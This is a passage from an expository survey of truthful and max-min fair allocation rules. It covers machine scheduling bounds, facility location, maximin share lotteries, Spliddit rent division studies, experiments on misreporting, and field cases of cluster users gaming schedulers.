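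The rule stays truthful even if the owners see the coin tosses in advance. A weaker requirement is that a rule be *truthful in expectation*, meaning that an honest report gives a member the best average result over the rule's lottery, whatever the others report. Pinyan Lu and Changyuan Yu found such a rule with a ratio of $(n+5)/2$. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved that no such rule can have a ratio below $(n+1)/2$. With ten machines, the best ratio is therefore 10 without lotteries and between 5.5 and 7.5 with them.

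Ordinary schedules may never come close to these bounds. The 2023 proof needs a huge number of tasks, each of which one machine could do in no time. If each of three people is fastest at a different one of three chores, minimising the total gives the best division. Mu'alem and Schapira cite a result by Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Maria Kyropoulou for tasks whose times are independent random draws, with the same probabilities for every machine. In that case, the ratio of the rule that minimises the total grows no faster than $\ln n / \ln\ln n$.

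It also helps if the planner knows in advance that every task takes one of two times, "low" or "high". A truthful rule can then achieve a ratio of 2 for any number of machines. Some loss can remain even when honesty only has to be best on average. Mu'alem and Schapira construct a case with two machines and three tasks in which no Bayesian truthful rule without lotteries has a ratio below 1.2.

### Placing a facility on a line

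Without payments, a planner can still get a good ratio if members differ only in where they live. Suppose people live along a straight road, and each person's loss is the distance from their home to a new post office. The largest loss is smallest when the post office is halfway between the two outermost homes, which is at 5 km if those homes are at 0 and 10 km. But if the person at 10 km claims to live at 20 km, the planner builds the post office at 10 km, where that person actually lives.

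Putting the post office at the leftmost reported home is truthful, because the person who lives there already has it next door and anyone else could only move it further away by lying. If the outermost homes are a distance $L$ apart, the longest trip is $L$, compared with $L/2$ if the post office were at the midpoint, so the ratio is 2. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013), by Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz, proves that any fixed position in the order, such as the median, also gives a ratio of 2, and that no truthful rule without lotteries can do better.

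To see why, suppose two people live at 0 and 1 and a truthful rule has a ratio below 2. The rule must then put the post office strictly between them, at some point $y$. Now suppose the second person really lives at $y$. An honest report must put the post office strictly between 0 and $y$, but claiming to live at 1 puts it at $y$, where this person lives, so the rule is not truthful.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also found a lottery with a ratio of 3/2. It chooses the leftmost home with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. The average largest distance is then $\tfrac14 L + \tfrac14 L + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{L}{2} = \tfrac34 L$. If the rightmost person exaggerates by a distance $d$, the midpoint moves at most $d/2$ closer to them, which reduces their average distance by at most $d/4$. But the rightmost point moves $d$ further away, which increases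 their average distance by $d/4$.

No truthful lottery has a lower ratio, and *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) describes the problem of placing one facility on a line as settled. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) finds similar limits when one facility is already in place. The best truthful rule without lotteries again has a ratio of 2, and no truthful lottery can get below 1.5.

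### A guarantee that compares nobody

When goods are indivisible, no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee any fraction of the best possible smallest value, as the earlier counterexample with two goods showed. Researchers have therefore turned to a different standard, the *maximin share*, which Eric Budish introduced. A member's maximin share is the most that member could secure by dividing the goods into one bundle per member and taking the worst bundle. It equals the max-min value the group would reach if everyone shared that member's valuation.

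Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016), in *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, give an example with three members and five goods. Here it is with each member's values rescaled to whole numbers:

| | a | b | c | d | e | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Member 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Allocating item a to member 1, items b and c to member 2, and items d and e to member 3 gives each member at least their share. Rescaling a member's values doesn't change this, because doubling the values also doubles the share. The planner therefore doesn't need to compare one member's values with another's.

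With two members and two goods, each member's share is the value of the good they like less. The planner can meet both shares without asking for reports by giving each member one good. But the new standard gives no priority to the badly off. Someone who gets little from any of the goods has a small share, so a small benefit is enough to meet it.

If honesty is not a concern, two members can always get their full shares. One divides the goods into two bundles that are as equal as possible, and the other chooses. With three or more members, sometimes no allocation gives everyone their full share, but there is always one that gives everyone at least 7/9 of it. Two groups of researchers proved in November 2026 that the guaranteed fraction approaches 1 as the number of members grows.

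### Truthful rules without lotteries

Dividing and choosing is not truthful, because a divider who knows the other member's tastes can gain by shifting the division. A simple truthful rule for two members lets member 1 take one good and gives member 2 the rest. Member 2 misses only one good, so they get at least one whole bundle of any division into two, and therefore at least their share. Member 1 may do much worse. With $m$ goods, the smaller bundle in member 1's own division contains at most $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor$ goods, each worth no more than their favourite, so the favourite is worth at least $1/\lfloor m/2 \rfloor$ of their share. That is a fifth with ten goods and a fiftieth with a hundred.

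Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2018), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, prove that no truthful rule for two members does better if it gives out every good and uses no lottery. Suppose one member could secure two particular goods whatever the other reported. If the other valued only those two goods, and valued them equally, they would get nothing, although their share is worth one of the goods. So a rule that guarantees each member any fraction of their share cannot let either member be sure of more than one good.

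The hard cases again look unusual. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis prove that when members' values are drawn from any of a wide range of probability distributions, a simple truthful lottery gives every member as close to their full maximin share as we like, if there are enough goods. Even giving each good to a random member works well when there are many goods of similar value, because each member gets close to $1/n$ of their value for all the goods, and a maximin share can never be more than that.

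### Truthful lotteries that are fair after the draw

The lotteries in this line of research must be truthful in expectation and meet their guarantee for every possible result of the draw. Members who add up the values of their goods and care about the average total can judge a lottery from only their chance of getting each good. The planner can therefore proceed as in the lottery of Halpern and colleagues for binary values, first choosing chances that make honest reporting each member's best choice and then finding a lottery over fair allocations that produces those chances.

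Suppose Ann and Ben both rank four goods in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. One truthful lottery tosses a coin to decide who gets one good and who gets the other three. Each has a 1/2 chance of getting any given good, but the person who gets one good may end up with a small fraction of their share. A different coin toss gives one person goods 1 and 4 and the other goods 2 and 3. The chances are the same, but each person always gets two goods.

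Xiaolin Bu and Biaoshuai Tao used this approach in 2025 to guarantee every member $1/n$ of their share. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) raised this to $1/(H_{n-1}+2)$, where $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ grows like the logarithm of $k$. In the first step, members take one good each in turn, and the last also gets everything left over. Each member's chance of getting each good is averaged over $n$ orders, with each member last in one of them. This rule uses only members' rankings of the goods, and no rule that does so can guarantee more than $1/H_n$, even if everyone is honest.

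In September 2026, Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, reached 1/6 for any number of members. Each member nominates their $n-1$ favourite goods, and member $i$'s chance of getting good $g$ is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{[\,i \text{ nominates } g\,]}{n} - \frac{\text{number of others who nominate } g}{n(n-1)},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the member nominates the good and 0 if not. A member's own report affects only the middle term, which adds $1/n$ of the value of the goods they nominate. Nominating the true favourites makes this as large as possible.

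The planner then uses the reported values to find fair allocations with these chances. Members cannot gain by lying about their values, because a lie can change the allocations but not the chances. A random draw first gives out goods worth at least a sixth of a member's share, and members who miss out receive extra goods of lower value.

| Members | Bu and Tao | Rankings only | Nominations and values |
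|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ranking rule guarantees more than 1/6 in groups of up to 31 members. For two members, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag give a separate truthful lottery that guarantees 2/3.

### Three reports that rule out more than two thirds

Babaioff and Frosh proved in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (November 2026) that the best maximin share guarantee a truthful rule can give is 2/3 for two members, at most 6/7 for three, and at most 9/10 for four or more. These limits hold even if the planner may throw goods away.

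Their proof for two members uses four goods and three reports. Suppose a truthful lottery always gave each member more than 2/3 of their maximin share. Multiplying the values in report B by 3, which changes nothing, makes all the shares equal to 3:

| Report | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | $2+\delta$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
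| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each member must get more than 2, and we choose $\delta > 0$ small enough that they must also get more than $2+\delta$. A member who reports A or C must then get either their favourite good or all three of the others. A member who reports B needs at least two goods, including good 1 or good 2.

1. *A faces C.* Both must get their favourite, because anyone who missed it would need all the other goods and leave too little for the other member. Goods 3 and 4 are worth 1 each to both, so the two members' values add up to at most 8.
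2. *Either of them could report B.* If A does so, C must still get good 1, because C's only other acceptable bundle would leave just one good. The liar gets good 2 and at least one of goods 3 and 4, worth at least 4 to someone whose true values are A. In the same way, C could secure at least 4 by reporting B. Honesty must therefore give each of them at least 4, and since the total is at most 8, each gets exactly 4 on average.
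3. *B faces C.* A member with values A must not gain by reporting B, so that report can't be worth more than 4 to them on average. It always wins good 2 and at least one of goods 3 and 4, so it must win exactly one of them. A member whose true values are B therefore gets $2 + 1 = 3$ by being honest.
4. *C faces C.* One member gets good 1 and the other gets the remaining three. At least one of the two members has a chance of 1/2 or less of getting good 1. If that member's true values are B, the three goods are worth 4 to them and good 1 is worth $2+\delta$. Reporting C gives them at least $\tfrac12(2+\delta) + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 3 + \delta/2$ on average, which is more than the 3 they would get by being honest.

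Steps 1 to 3 apply whichever member plays which part, so a rule that treats the two members differently is subject to the same limit. If both members were honest, divide and choose would give them their full shares, so the missing third is due entirely to requiring truthfulness.

For larger groups, Babaioff and Frosh use $n+5$ goods. Everyone has the same values, which add up to slightly less than $10n$, so some member gets less than 10 on average when everyone is honest. That member can misreport so that every allocation giving each member more than 9/10 of their share, judged by the reports, also gives the liar goods truly worth at least 10. A truthful rule therefore cannot always give everyone more than 9/10 of their share. With so few goods, an allocation that meets every share always exists, so this loss too comes only from requiring truthfulness. It remains even if everyone publicly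 agrees on the ranking of the goods and only the values are private.

The gap between 1/6 and 9/10 is still wide. For groups of moderate size, the 9/10 ceiling is above even the best known guarantee without truthfulness, which is 4/5 for four members and 7/9 for any larger number. Groups of two, groups of three and very large groups are the only ones for which the ceilings prove that truthful rules must do worse than rules in general.

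### A little slack, and very large groups

A planner might accept a rule under which lying pays slightly. Suppose honesty must always give a member at least $1-\delta$ times what any lie would, where $\delta$ now measures the slack. Babaioff and Frosh show that to guarantee a fraction $\alpha$ above the ceilings, a rule needs

$$\delta \ge \frac{3\alpha-2}{18+6\alpha} \ \text{ for two members}, \qquad \delta \ge \frac{10\alpha-9}{10\,\alpha\, n} \ \text{ for } n \ge 3.$$

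Guaranteeing the full share therefore requires a slack of at least 4.2 per cent for two members, 1 per cent for ten and 0.1 per cent for a hundred, and may require more. The proof thus leaves open whether a rule for a large group could exceed the ceiling if it tolerated gains from lying that few people would notice.

Another November 2026 paper, *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026), shows how small such gains can become when many people share many copies of the same goods. It considers problems such as giving students whole course schedules. The planner fixes in advance a large model population, with known proportions of each type of student and a known number of seats per student, and chooses an efficient lottery for it in which nobody would prefer another student's prospects. For the real population, the planner maximises a weighted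 total of values, with weights taken from the model, and stays as close to the model lottery as possible.

When the population is large, one student's report hardly changes the overall allocation, so a student who lies gets roughly the lottery intended for another type, which they do not prefer to their own. Echenique and colleagues prove that envy and the gain from lying shrink towards zero as the population grows, if the reported types and the supplies are close to those in the model. The other students do not have to report honestly.

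This result does not raise Babaioff and Frosh's upper bounds, because it concerns fairness before the draw. If two members toss a coin for two identical goods and the winner takes both, neither envies the other's prospects and neither can gain by lying. But the loser gets nothing, although their maximin share is one good. The result is useful to a university that assigns thousands of seats every year and knows roughly what its students want, but it offers little to three heirs dividing a house, a car and a piano, because each heir's report can change the whole allocation.

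## Experiments and user studies: which divisions people call fair, and whether they misreport

When two or three people share a flat, a single report can change the whole division. Many such groups have used Spliddit, a free website that the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman, then a student, launched in November 2014. By 2017, people had used it for more than 25,000 rent divisions, according to *Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017). Spliddit applies a max-min rule to real flats, so researchers can ask its users whether they find the result fair. It is harder to learn whether users report honestly, because only they know their true values. Most of the evidence on lying comes from theory and laboratories.

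### How Spliddit sets the rents

Each flatmate divides the total rent among the rooms according to what each room is worth to them, so everyone's values add up to the total rent. A flatmate's surplus is the value they gave their room minus its rent.

At first the website looked for any envy-free solution, and some of the results were odd. Suppose three flatmates share a flat that rents for 3,000, and each values a different room at 3,000 and the other two at nothing. If the first pays the whole rent and the others pay nothing, the division is envy-free, because the first flatmate would have a surplus of zero in any room. Paying 1,000 each is also envy-free, and most people would think it much fairer.

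Gal, Mash and colleagues, in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, choose among the envy-free solutions in two steps:

1. Assign the rooms so that the total value is as large as possible.
2. Among the envy-free rents for that assignment, choose those that make the smallest surplus as large as possible.

If several assignments tie in the first step, any of them can be used, because the same rents are envy-free for all of them and each person's surplus is the same whichever one is chosen. The second step is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. Spliddit has used this method since April 2015.

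Two flatmates share a rent of 1,000. The first values the large room at 600 and the small one at 400, and the second values each at 500. The first gets the large room, because that assignment is worth 1,100 in total and the other is worth 900. Any rent between 500 and 600 for the large room is envy-free. At 550 and 450 each flatmate has a surplus of 50, and any other rents would leave one of them with less. If each flatmate's values add up to the rent, two flatmates can always have equal surpluses without envy. Ann and Ben could not in the earlier example because Ann's values added up to more than the rent.

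With three flatmates, equal surpluses may be impossible. Gal and colleagues give an example that users submitted, with a total rent of 2,935:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate 1 | 2,227 | 708 | 0 |
| Flatmate 2 | 258 | 1,378 | 1,299 |
| Flatmate 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 935 |

Each flatmate gets the room with their own number, at rents of about 1,813, 600 and 521, which leaves surpluses of 414, 778 and 414. Flatmate 2 has the largest surplus, but little of it can be shifted to the others. Flatmate 2 values room 2 only 79 more than room 3, and room 2's rent is already 79 higher, so raising that rent alone would make flatmate 2 prefer room 3. Raising both rents together would reduce flatmate 3's surplus.

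Gal and colleagues prove that, among envy-free rents, the max-min rents always have the smallest gap between the largest and smallest surplus. In this example the gap is 364. Rents with the smallest gap are not always max-min, because other envy-free rents here have the same gap but leave surpluses of 656, 656 and 292.

At these rents, flatmate 2 is indifferent between rooms 2 and 3, and would envy flatmate 3 if they valued room 3 even slightly more. *Robust Rental Harmony* criticises Spliddit for returning such borderline solutions, and recommends the rents that are as far from envy as possible. In the example with two flatmates, the max-min rents have that property, since 550 is halfway between 500 and 600.

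A more common complaint is that the assigned room is unaffordable. *Expressive mechanisms for equitable rent division on a budget* (Velez, 2019) quotes a user who had the tightest budget in the flat and got a room that was too expensive. The surplus formula counts every extra dollar of rent equally, so someone who would pay 500 for a large room or 300 for a small one may get the large room for 700, even if paying more than 500 means going into debt. *Fair Rent Division on a Budget* (Procaccia, Velez and Yu, 2020) gives an algorithm that determines whether any envy-free solution keeps everyone within their budget, and Gangam and colleagues let each flatmate set a separate limit for each room. Sometimes no solution satisfies all the limits.

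### What users thought of the result

Gal and colleagues examined how much the second step matters using 1,358 rent problems that users submitted in 2015, excluding demonstrations. For the problems with two, three or four flatmates, they compared the max-min rents with an arbitrary envy-free solution, found by a computer given no further objective.

| Flatmates | Rise in the smallest surplus | Fall in the gap between largest and smallest |
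|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% of the rent | 11% of the rent |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |
| All | 4% | 9% |

The max-min rents can't do worse on either measure, so the comparison shows only how much better they do. On a rent of 1,000, the worst-off flatmate gains about 40.

Gal and colleagues then emailed 344 people who had used the website in 2015, and 46 of them (13 per cent) took part in a study that paid $10. Each saw two solutions to their own flat's problem, in random order. Both gave each person the same room, but one used the max-min rents and the other the arbitrary envy-free rents. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the other flatmates' names and shifted their values by up to 15 per cent. Participants rated how happy they were with their own room and rent, and how fair the result was for the others, on a scale from 1 to 5.

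| Average rating | Arbitrary envy-free rents | Max-min rents |
|---|---|---|
| Own room and rent | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| Fairness to the others | 2.82 | 4.15 |

The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.04). In one flat, the arbitrary rents gave the flatmates surpluses of 21, 186 and 825, while the max-min rents gave each of them 344. The flatmate with a surplus of 21 wrote, "It looks like I am overpaying."

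The rooms and the total rent are the same in both solutions, so the max-min rents only move surplus from one flatmate to another. A flatmate whose surplus drops from 825 to 344 has no selfish reason to be happier. The higher average rating therefore suggests either that an extra dollar matters more to people who are doing badly, or that people dislike being far ahead of their flatmates.

Several things weaken the result. The participants had chosen to use a fairness website, had left an email address, which most users don't do, and had answered the invitation. The website switched to max-min rents in April 2015, so some of them may already have seen such rents for their own flat. Nobody rated an equal split of the rent, or any solution in which one flatmate envied another.

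The study also cannot show that people care about the smallest surplus, because the max-min rents also minimise the gap between flatmates' surpluses, and with two flatmates they always close it. Gal and colleagues believe that the smaller gap persuaded people more than the modest gain for the worst-off. Separating the two motives requires choices in which they conflict.

### When equality, the minimum and the total conflict

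Laboratory experiments can create such conflicts by offering choices between sums of money. In the first choice below, a person who dislikes unequal payoffs takes the equal ones, although both people would get more from the alternative. In the second, the max-min rule also selects the equal payoffs, and only the sum rule selects the larger total.

| Payoffs to two people | Smallest gap | Max-min | Largest total |
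|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5, or 6 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 9 | 6 and 9 |
| 5 and 5, or 4 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 9 |

In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), pairs of people bargained over equal and unequal payoffs. They could chat and make as many offers as they liked within a time limit, and any agreement was binding. They avoided equal payoffs when another agreement was better for both. Many pairs also gave up equal payoffs for a larger total, which the max-min rule would forbid. But each bargainer had money at stake, so the person who stood to get more had reason to push for the unequal split.

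Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reduced this problem in 2004 by having one person choose among divisions of money between three people, usually with the chooser's payoff the same in each. A mixture of concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and self-interest explained most of the choices. Theories based on dislike of inequality could not explain important parts of the data. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had reached a similar conclusion in 2002. In one of their tests, people chose between 400 for each of two people and 400 for the chooser with 750 for the other. About two thirds chose the second, as leximin recommends, although it created inequality and earned the chooser nothing extra.

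These results depend on who takes part. Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that Engelmann and Strobel's participants studied economics and business, where students learn early that a larger total is desirable. In the 2006 experiments, people from other fields cared much less about the total and more about equality.

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tried to reproduce Rawls's veil of ignorance. Groups of five students discussed principles for distributing income and had to agree on one before they knew which income each member would receive. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum or limiting the range. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. This is closer to Harsanyi's view than to Rawls's, but it is weak evidence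 about whether people find a max-min division fair once they know their positions. Choices made behind a veil don't distinguish students who like to gamble from students who approve of inequality.

In bargaining experiments, Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, find support for efficiency and symmetry, which the max-min rule (the egalitarian solution) satisfies, and evidence against scale invariance, which the rule violates. Scale invariance requires that doubling the numbers used to measure one person's payoffs should not change the agreement. Participants' agreements did change with such rescaling, as one would expect if people compare how much each side gets.

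Experiments on the division of goods give a more mixed picture. Gal and colleagues summarise several of them:

- Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe found that envy-freeness influenced people's choices, but that efficiency and reducing inequality came first.
- Gerald Schneider and Ulrike Krämer found that people preferred envy-free solutions to a divide-and-choose method.
- Nicolas Dupuis-Roy and Frédéric Gosselin found that people rated the results of fair-division algorithms below imperfect allocations that followed no fairness criterion at all.

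In these studies the experimenters chose the goods or told the participants what the goods were worth to them. Shah argues that people in such a setting care only about the money they will receive, so envy plays no part. The study by Gal and colleagues had only 46 participants, but its main advantage is that they were Spliddit users judging rooms they had actually had to divide among themselves.

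People's choices in the laboratory suggest that they care about the worst-off, but do not give them the absolute priority that the equity axiom requires. They will often accept less for the person at the bottom if the others gain enough.

### How much flatmates could gain by lying

The flatmate who values the large room at 600 can lower its rent by claiming to value the rooms at 550 and 450. The rent is then 525, halfway between the two flatmates' reported values for the room, so the liar's true surplus rises from 50 to 75 and the honest flatmate's falls from 50 to 25. Claiming 501 and 499 would lower the rent to about 500 and give the liar almost all of the combined surplus.

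No choice of envy-free rents removes this problem. In *Budget balance, fairness, and minimal manipulability*, Andersson, Ehlers and Svensson (2014) prove that, for any given set of true values, either somebody can gain by lying under every envy-free rule that collects exactly the fixed rent, or nobody can gain under any of them. A website that switches between these rules can change who is able to gain by lying and by how much, but not whether anyone is able to.

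Andersson, Svensson and Ehlers (2014), in *Least Manipulable Envy-free Rules in Economies with Indivisibilities*, prove that the most a member can gain by misreporting is their surplus in their favourite envy-free solution minus their surplus under the rule when everybody is honest. To gain this much, a member works out the rents in that favourite solution and reports them as their values, adding a little for the room they want. In the flat with two people, the first flatmate's favourite rents are 500 and 500, which is why a claim of 501 and 499 works so well.

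The gains of all the members add up to the same total under every envy-free rule, so a rule can reduce one person's temptation only by increasing another's. Andersson and colleagues define a *least manipulable* rule as one that makes the largest possible gain as small as it can be. When surplus is value minus rent, such a rule gives everybody the same possible gain. For the flat with three people, the figures are as follows:

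| | Best envy-free surplus | Max-min surplus | Most they can gain by lying under max-min | Surplus under the least manipulable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate 1 | 1,232 | 414 | 818 | 889 |
| Flatmate 2 | 884 | 778 | 107 | 542 |
| Flatmate 3 | 516 | 414 | 102 | 173 |

Under the max-min rule, flatmate 1 could cut their rent from 1,813 to about 995 by lying. Under the least manipulable rule, nobody could gain more than 342 by lying, but the worst-off flatmate, flatmate 3, would have a surplus of only 173 when everyone is honest, compared with 414 under max-min. With two flatmates there is no such trade-off, because the max-min rents already give both the same possible gain from lying.

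One could also compare rules by how many people can gain by lying instead of by how much they gain. By that standard, the best rules give as many members as possible their favourite envy-free solution. This can leave the others with little surplus. For example, if flatmate 1 gets their favourite rents, flatmate 3's surplus is about 5.

The previous section described course assignments in which one student's influence fades as the population grows. In room assignment, by contrast, Andersson and colleagues show that each member's largest possible gain from misreporting stays the same if the group grows by adding exact copies of its members and rooms.

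When everyone misreports, they limit how much one another can gain. Velez considers flatmates who know each other's preferences and all report whatever serves them best. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by changing their own report, the possible results are exactly the solutions that are envy-free under the true preferences, so the rooms still go where they are worth most. But the smallest surplus is no longer guaranteed to be as large as possible, since flatmate 3's surplus could be anywhere from 0 to 516.

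Adding budgets weakens this protection. Velez also lets members report how painful it is to pay more than they budgeted for housing. The result still holds if the rule caps how much pain a member can report. Without a cap, some envy-free rules for three or more members have equilibria that leave everyone worse off than necessary.

### Whether flatmates know enough to lie

All these gains depend on the liar knowing the others' values. Suppose the first flatmate, who values the large room at 600 and the small one at 400, understates the large room's value by too much, reporting 490 and 510. The second flatmate then appears to value the large room more and gets it. The first gets the small room at a rent of 505, which leaves a surplus of −105.

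A flatmate who knows nothing has little to gain. Suppose the first flatmate thinks that the second's value for the large room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and that the second will report it honestly. If the first reports $r$ for the large room, their expected surplus is

$$\text{constant} - \frac{3}{2000}\Bigl(r - \frac{1700}{3}\Bigr)^2.$$

The first flatmate's best report is about 567 instead of the true 600, which raises their expected surplus by less than 2 on a rent of 1,000. If they know that the second flatmate will report 500, lying can raise their surplus by almost 50.

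Gal and colleagues believe that lying plays no significant role on Spliddit, because users enter their values separately and most do not know how the method works. Shah adds that people who do not know their flatmates' preferences may want to report honestly to make sure they won't envy anyone. The calculation above supports these views for strangers, but less so for flatmates who have already discussed the rooms.

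We can't tell from the reports whether people misreported. Gal and colleagues plotted the values from two-person flats, and in many of them one or both flatmates' values were close to an even split. This may be because the rooms were similar, but the best lie for someone who knows little also moves their report towards an even split, from 600 to 567 in the example.

### An experiment in which the researchers knew the true values

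In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each item's value to each participant, and so can compare the result with what honest reports would have produced. Brown and Velez (2019), in *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions*, did this with 246 students at Texas A&M University. In each round, two students divided two items. In one version, both valued item A at 50 points, while one valued item B at 250 and the other at 290. Both bid, and the higher bidder took B and paid the other a sum based on the bids.

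An honest bid is the payment that would make a student equally happy with either item, which is 100 for the student who values B at 250 and 120 for the student who values it at 290. Bidding honestly guarantees them at least 150 and 170 points respectively, whatever the other does. If B goes to the student who values it more, the students' combined total is 20 points more than these guarantees, and how they split those 20 points depends on the payment.

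Brown and Velez tested three payments: the average of the two bids, the winner's bid and the loser's bid. If both students bid honestly, the average splits the extra points equally, the winner's bid gives them all to the student with the lower value, and the loser's bid gives them all to the student with the higher value. Spliddit uses the average for two flatmates.

The students played 40 rounds with changing partners. Their average gains, as fractions of the extra points, were:

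| Payment | Higher-value student, if both honest | Higher-value student, actual | Lower-value student, if both honest | Lower-value student, actual | B went to the right student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the bids | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Winner's bid | 0 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.12 | 76% |
| Loser's bid | 1 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.34 | 66% |

Item B always goes to the right student when both bid honestly, so with the average payment at least one of them must have misreported in about 28 per cent of the rounds. Misreporting was more common than that, because many false bids don't change who gets the items. Both students lost more than half of what honesty would have brought them, and they lost most when B went to the wrong student. The student with the higher value then fell short of what an honest bid would have secured by 0.72 of the extra points, and the other student by 0.28.

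When the payment depended on only one of the bids, misreporting reversed the intended result. Paying the winner's bid should favour the student with the lower value, but winners bid low and kept most of the gain. Paying the loser's bid should favour the student with the higher value, but losers raised the price by bidding high. Of the 164 students who played under these two rules, 82 per cent earned more in the role that misreporting favoured, and the advantage did not fade over the 40 rounds. Paying the average of the two bids treated the students alike, so it came closest of the three rules to equal gains.

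The students knew each other's values, which is realistic for a divorcing couple but much less so for strangers choosing rooms. The extra points were worth between $2 and $13, and the experimenters paid for only one of the 40 rounds, so a careless bid cost little and some of the false bids may have been mistakes.

People also misstate their values in other kinds of bargaining. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reviews experiments in which a buyer and a seller each name a price. It reports that buyers usually offer less than they would pay and sellers ask for more than they would accept. It also cites earlier researchers who paid people bonuses to discourage this and concluded that, in the short term, the urge to misrepresent was too strong for bonuses to work at a reasonable cost.

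However, some people tell the truth even when lying would earn them money. Velez cites an experiment by Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy in which people privately thought of a number, rolled a die and said whether the two matched. Nobody could check the answer. When a match earned $50, just under half claimed one, although only a sixth would be expected to have one by chance. If nobody denied a real match, about 40 per cent of those without a match lied, and the other 60 per cent gave up $50 by telling the truth.

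If some flatmates lie and others are honest, the liars gain at the honest ones' expense, because the total surplus is fixed once the rooms are assigned. In the two-person flat, an honest flatmate who shares with a well-informed liar keeps almost nothing of the surplus of 50 that the max-min rule was supposed to guarantee.

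## Field evidence: computing clusters, classrooms and school places

Brown and Velez could tell which bids were false because they had set the values themselves. A school authority or the operator of a computing cluster sees only what people ask for. Field records can still show that people change their behaviour when a rule rewards it, but they seldom show what people need or want.

### Users who got round the scheduler

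In a computing cluster, many teams share a large set of machines, and a program called a scheduler decides whose work runs next. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the slides for a 2011 talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes two companies whose users gamed the rules.

The first company, a cloud provider, ran jobs in two stages. Map tasks process pieces of the data in parallel, and reduce tasks combine the results. Each task ran in a slot, a fixed portion of a machine, and the company set separate quotas for map and reduce slots. Some users discovered that the map quota was low, so they rewrote their map work to run in reduce slots.

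The second company, a search firm, gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example at 80 per cent of capacity. Users met this threshold by adding busy-loops, which occupy a processor without computing anything useful.

One of these rules was a quota and the other a utilisation threshold, so neither was max-min fairness. Max-min may also have played a part at the first company, because Hadoop, the standard software for such jobs, had schedulers that applied it to the number of slots. But the users there were evading the quota. The slides don't give the number of people who gamed the rules or how much they gained, so the cases are evidence that gaming happens, but not of how common it is.

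The busy-loops also show that recording what programs actually use, instead of relying on users' requests, does not solve the problem, because users can change their usage too. Padding helps a user most under a scheduler that tries to keep as much of the cluster busy as possible. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and two users have tasks that each need 1 processor and 2 GB. If both are honest, each gets half the memory. If the first user claims 2 processors per task, their tasks seem to make better use of the cluster, and in the slides' example their share rises to 95 per cent. Under dominant resource fairness, memory is still both users' dominant resource, so each still gets 50 GB.

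Users may also request too much without trying to game the system. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* explains that a task's needs vary over time and with its input, and that users have to request enough for the peak. Many create their jobs with tools that hide the details, so they rely on defaults or cautious guesses. Requests that exceed actual use are therefore not enough to tell a strategic user from a careful one.

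### Dominant resource fairness in cluster software

Ghodsi and colleagues ran dominant resource fairness inside Mesos, a cluster manager, on rented Amazon machines. The scheduler kept two users' shares of their dominant resources equal as their needs changed. Each held about 70 per cent while one needed mainly memory and the other mainly processors, and about 50 per cent when both needed mainly processors.

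They also compared the rule with Hadoop's equal division of slots. An operator who put too few slots on each machine left resources idle, and one who put too many made the machines thrash because the tasks together needed more memory than was available. Dominant resource fairness avoids having to choose a number of slots because it counts processors and memory directly. It also shortened completion times in a simulation of a week of Facebook's jobs. These tests measured speed and sharing, and did not include users who misreported their needs.

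The rule has since spread to software for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) describes the rule as the theoretical basis for fair sharing in Kueue, which queues Kubernetes jobs. Another Kubernetes scheduler, Kube-Batch, runs the next task from the job with the smallest dominant share, according to its design note *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*.

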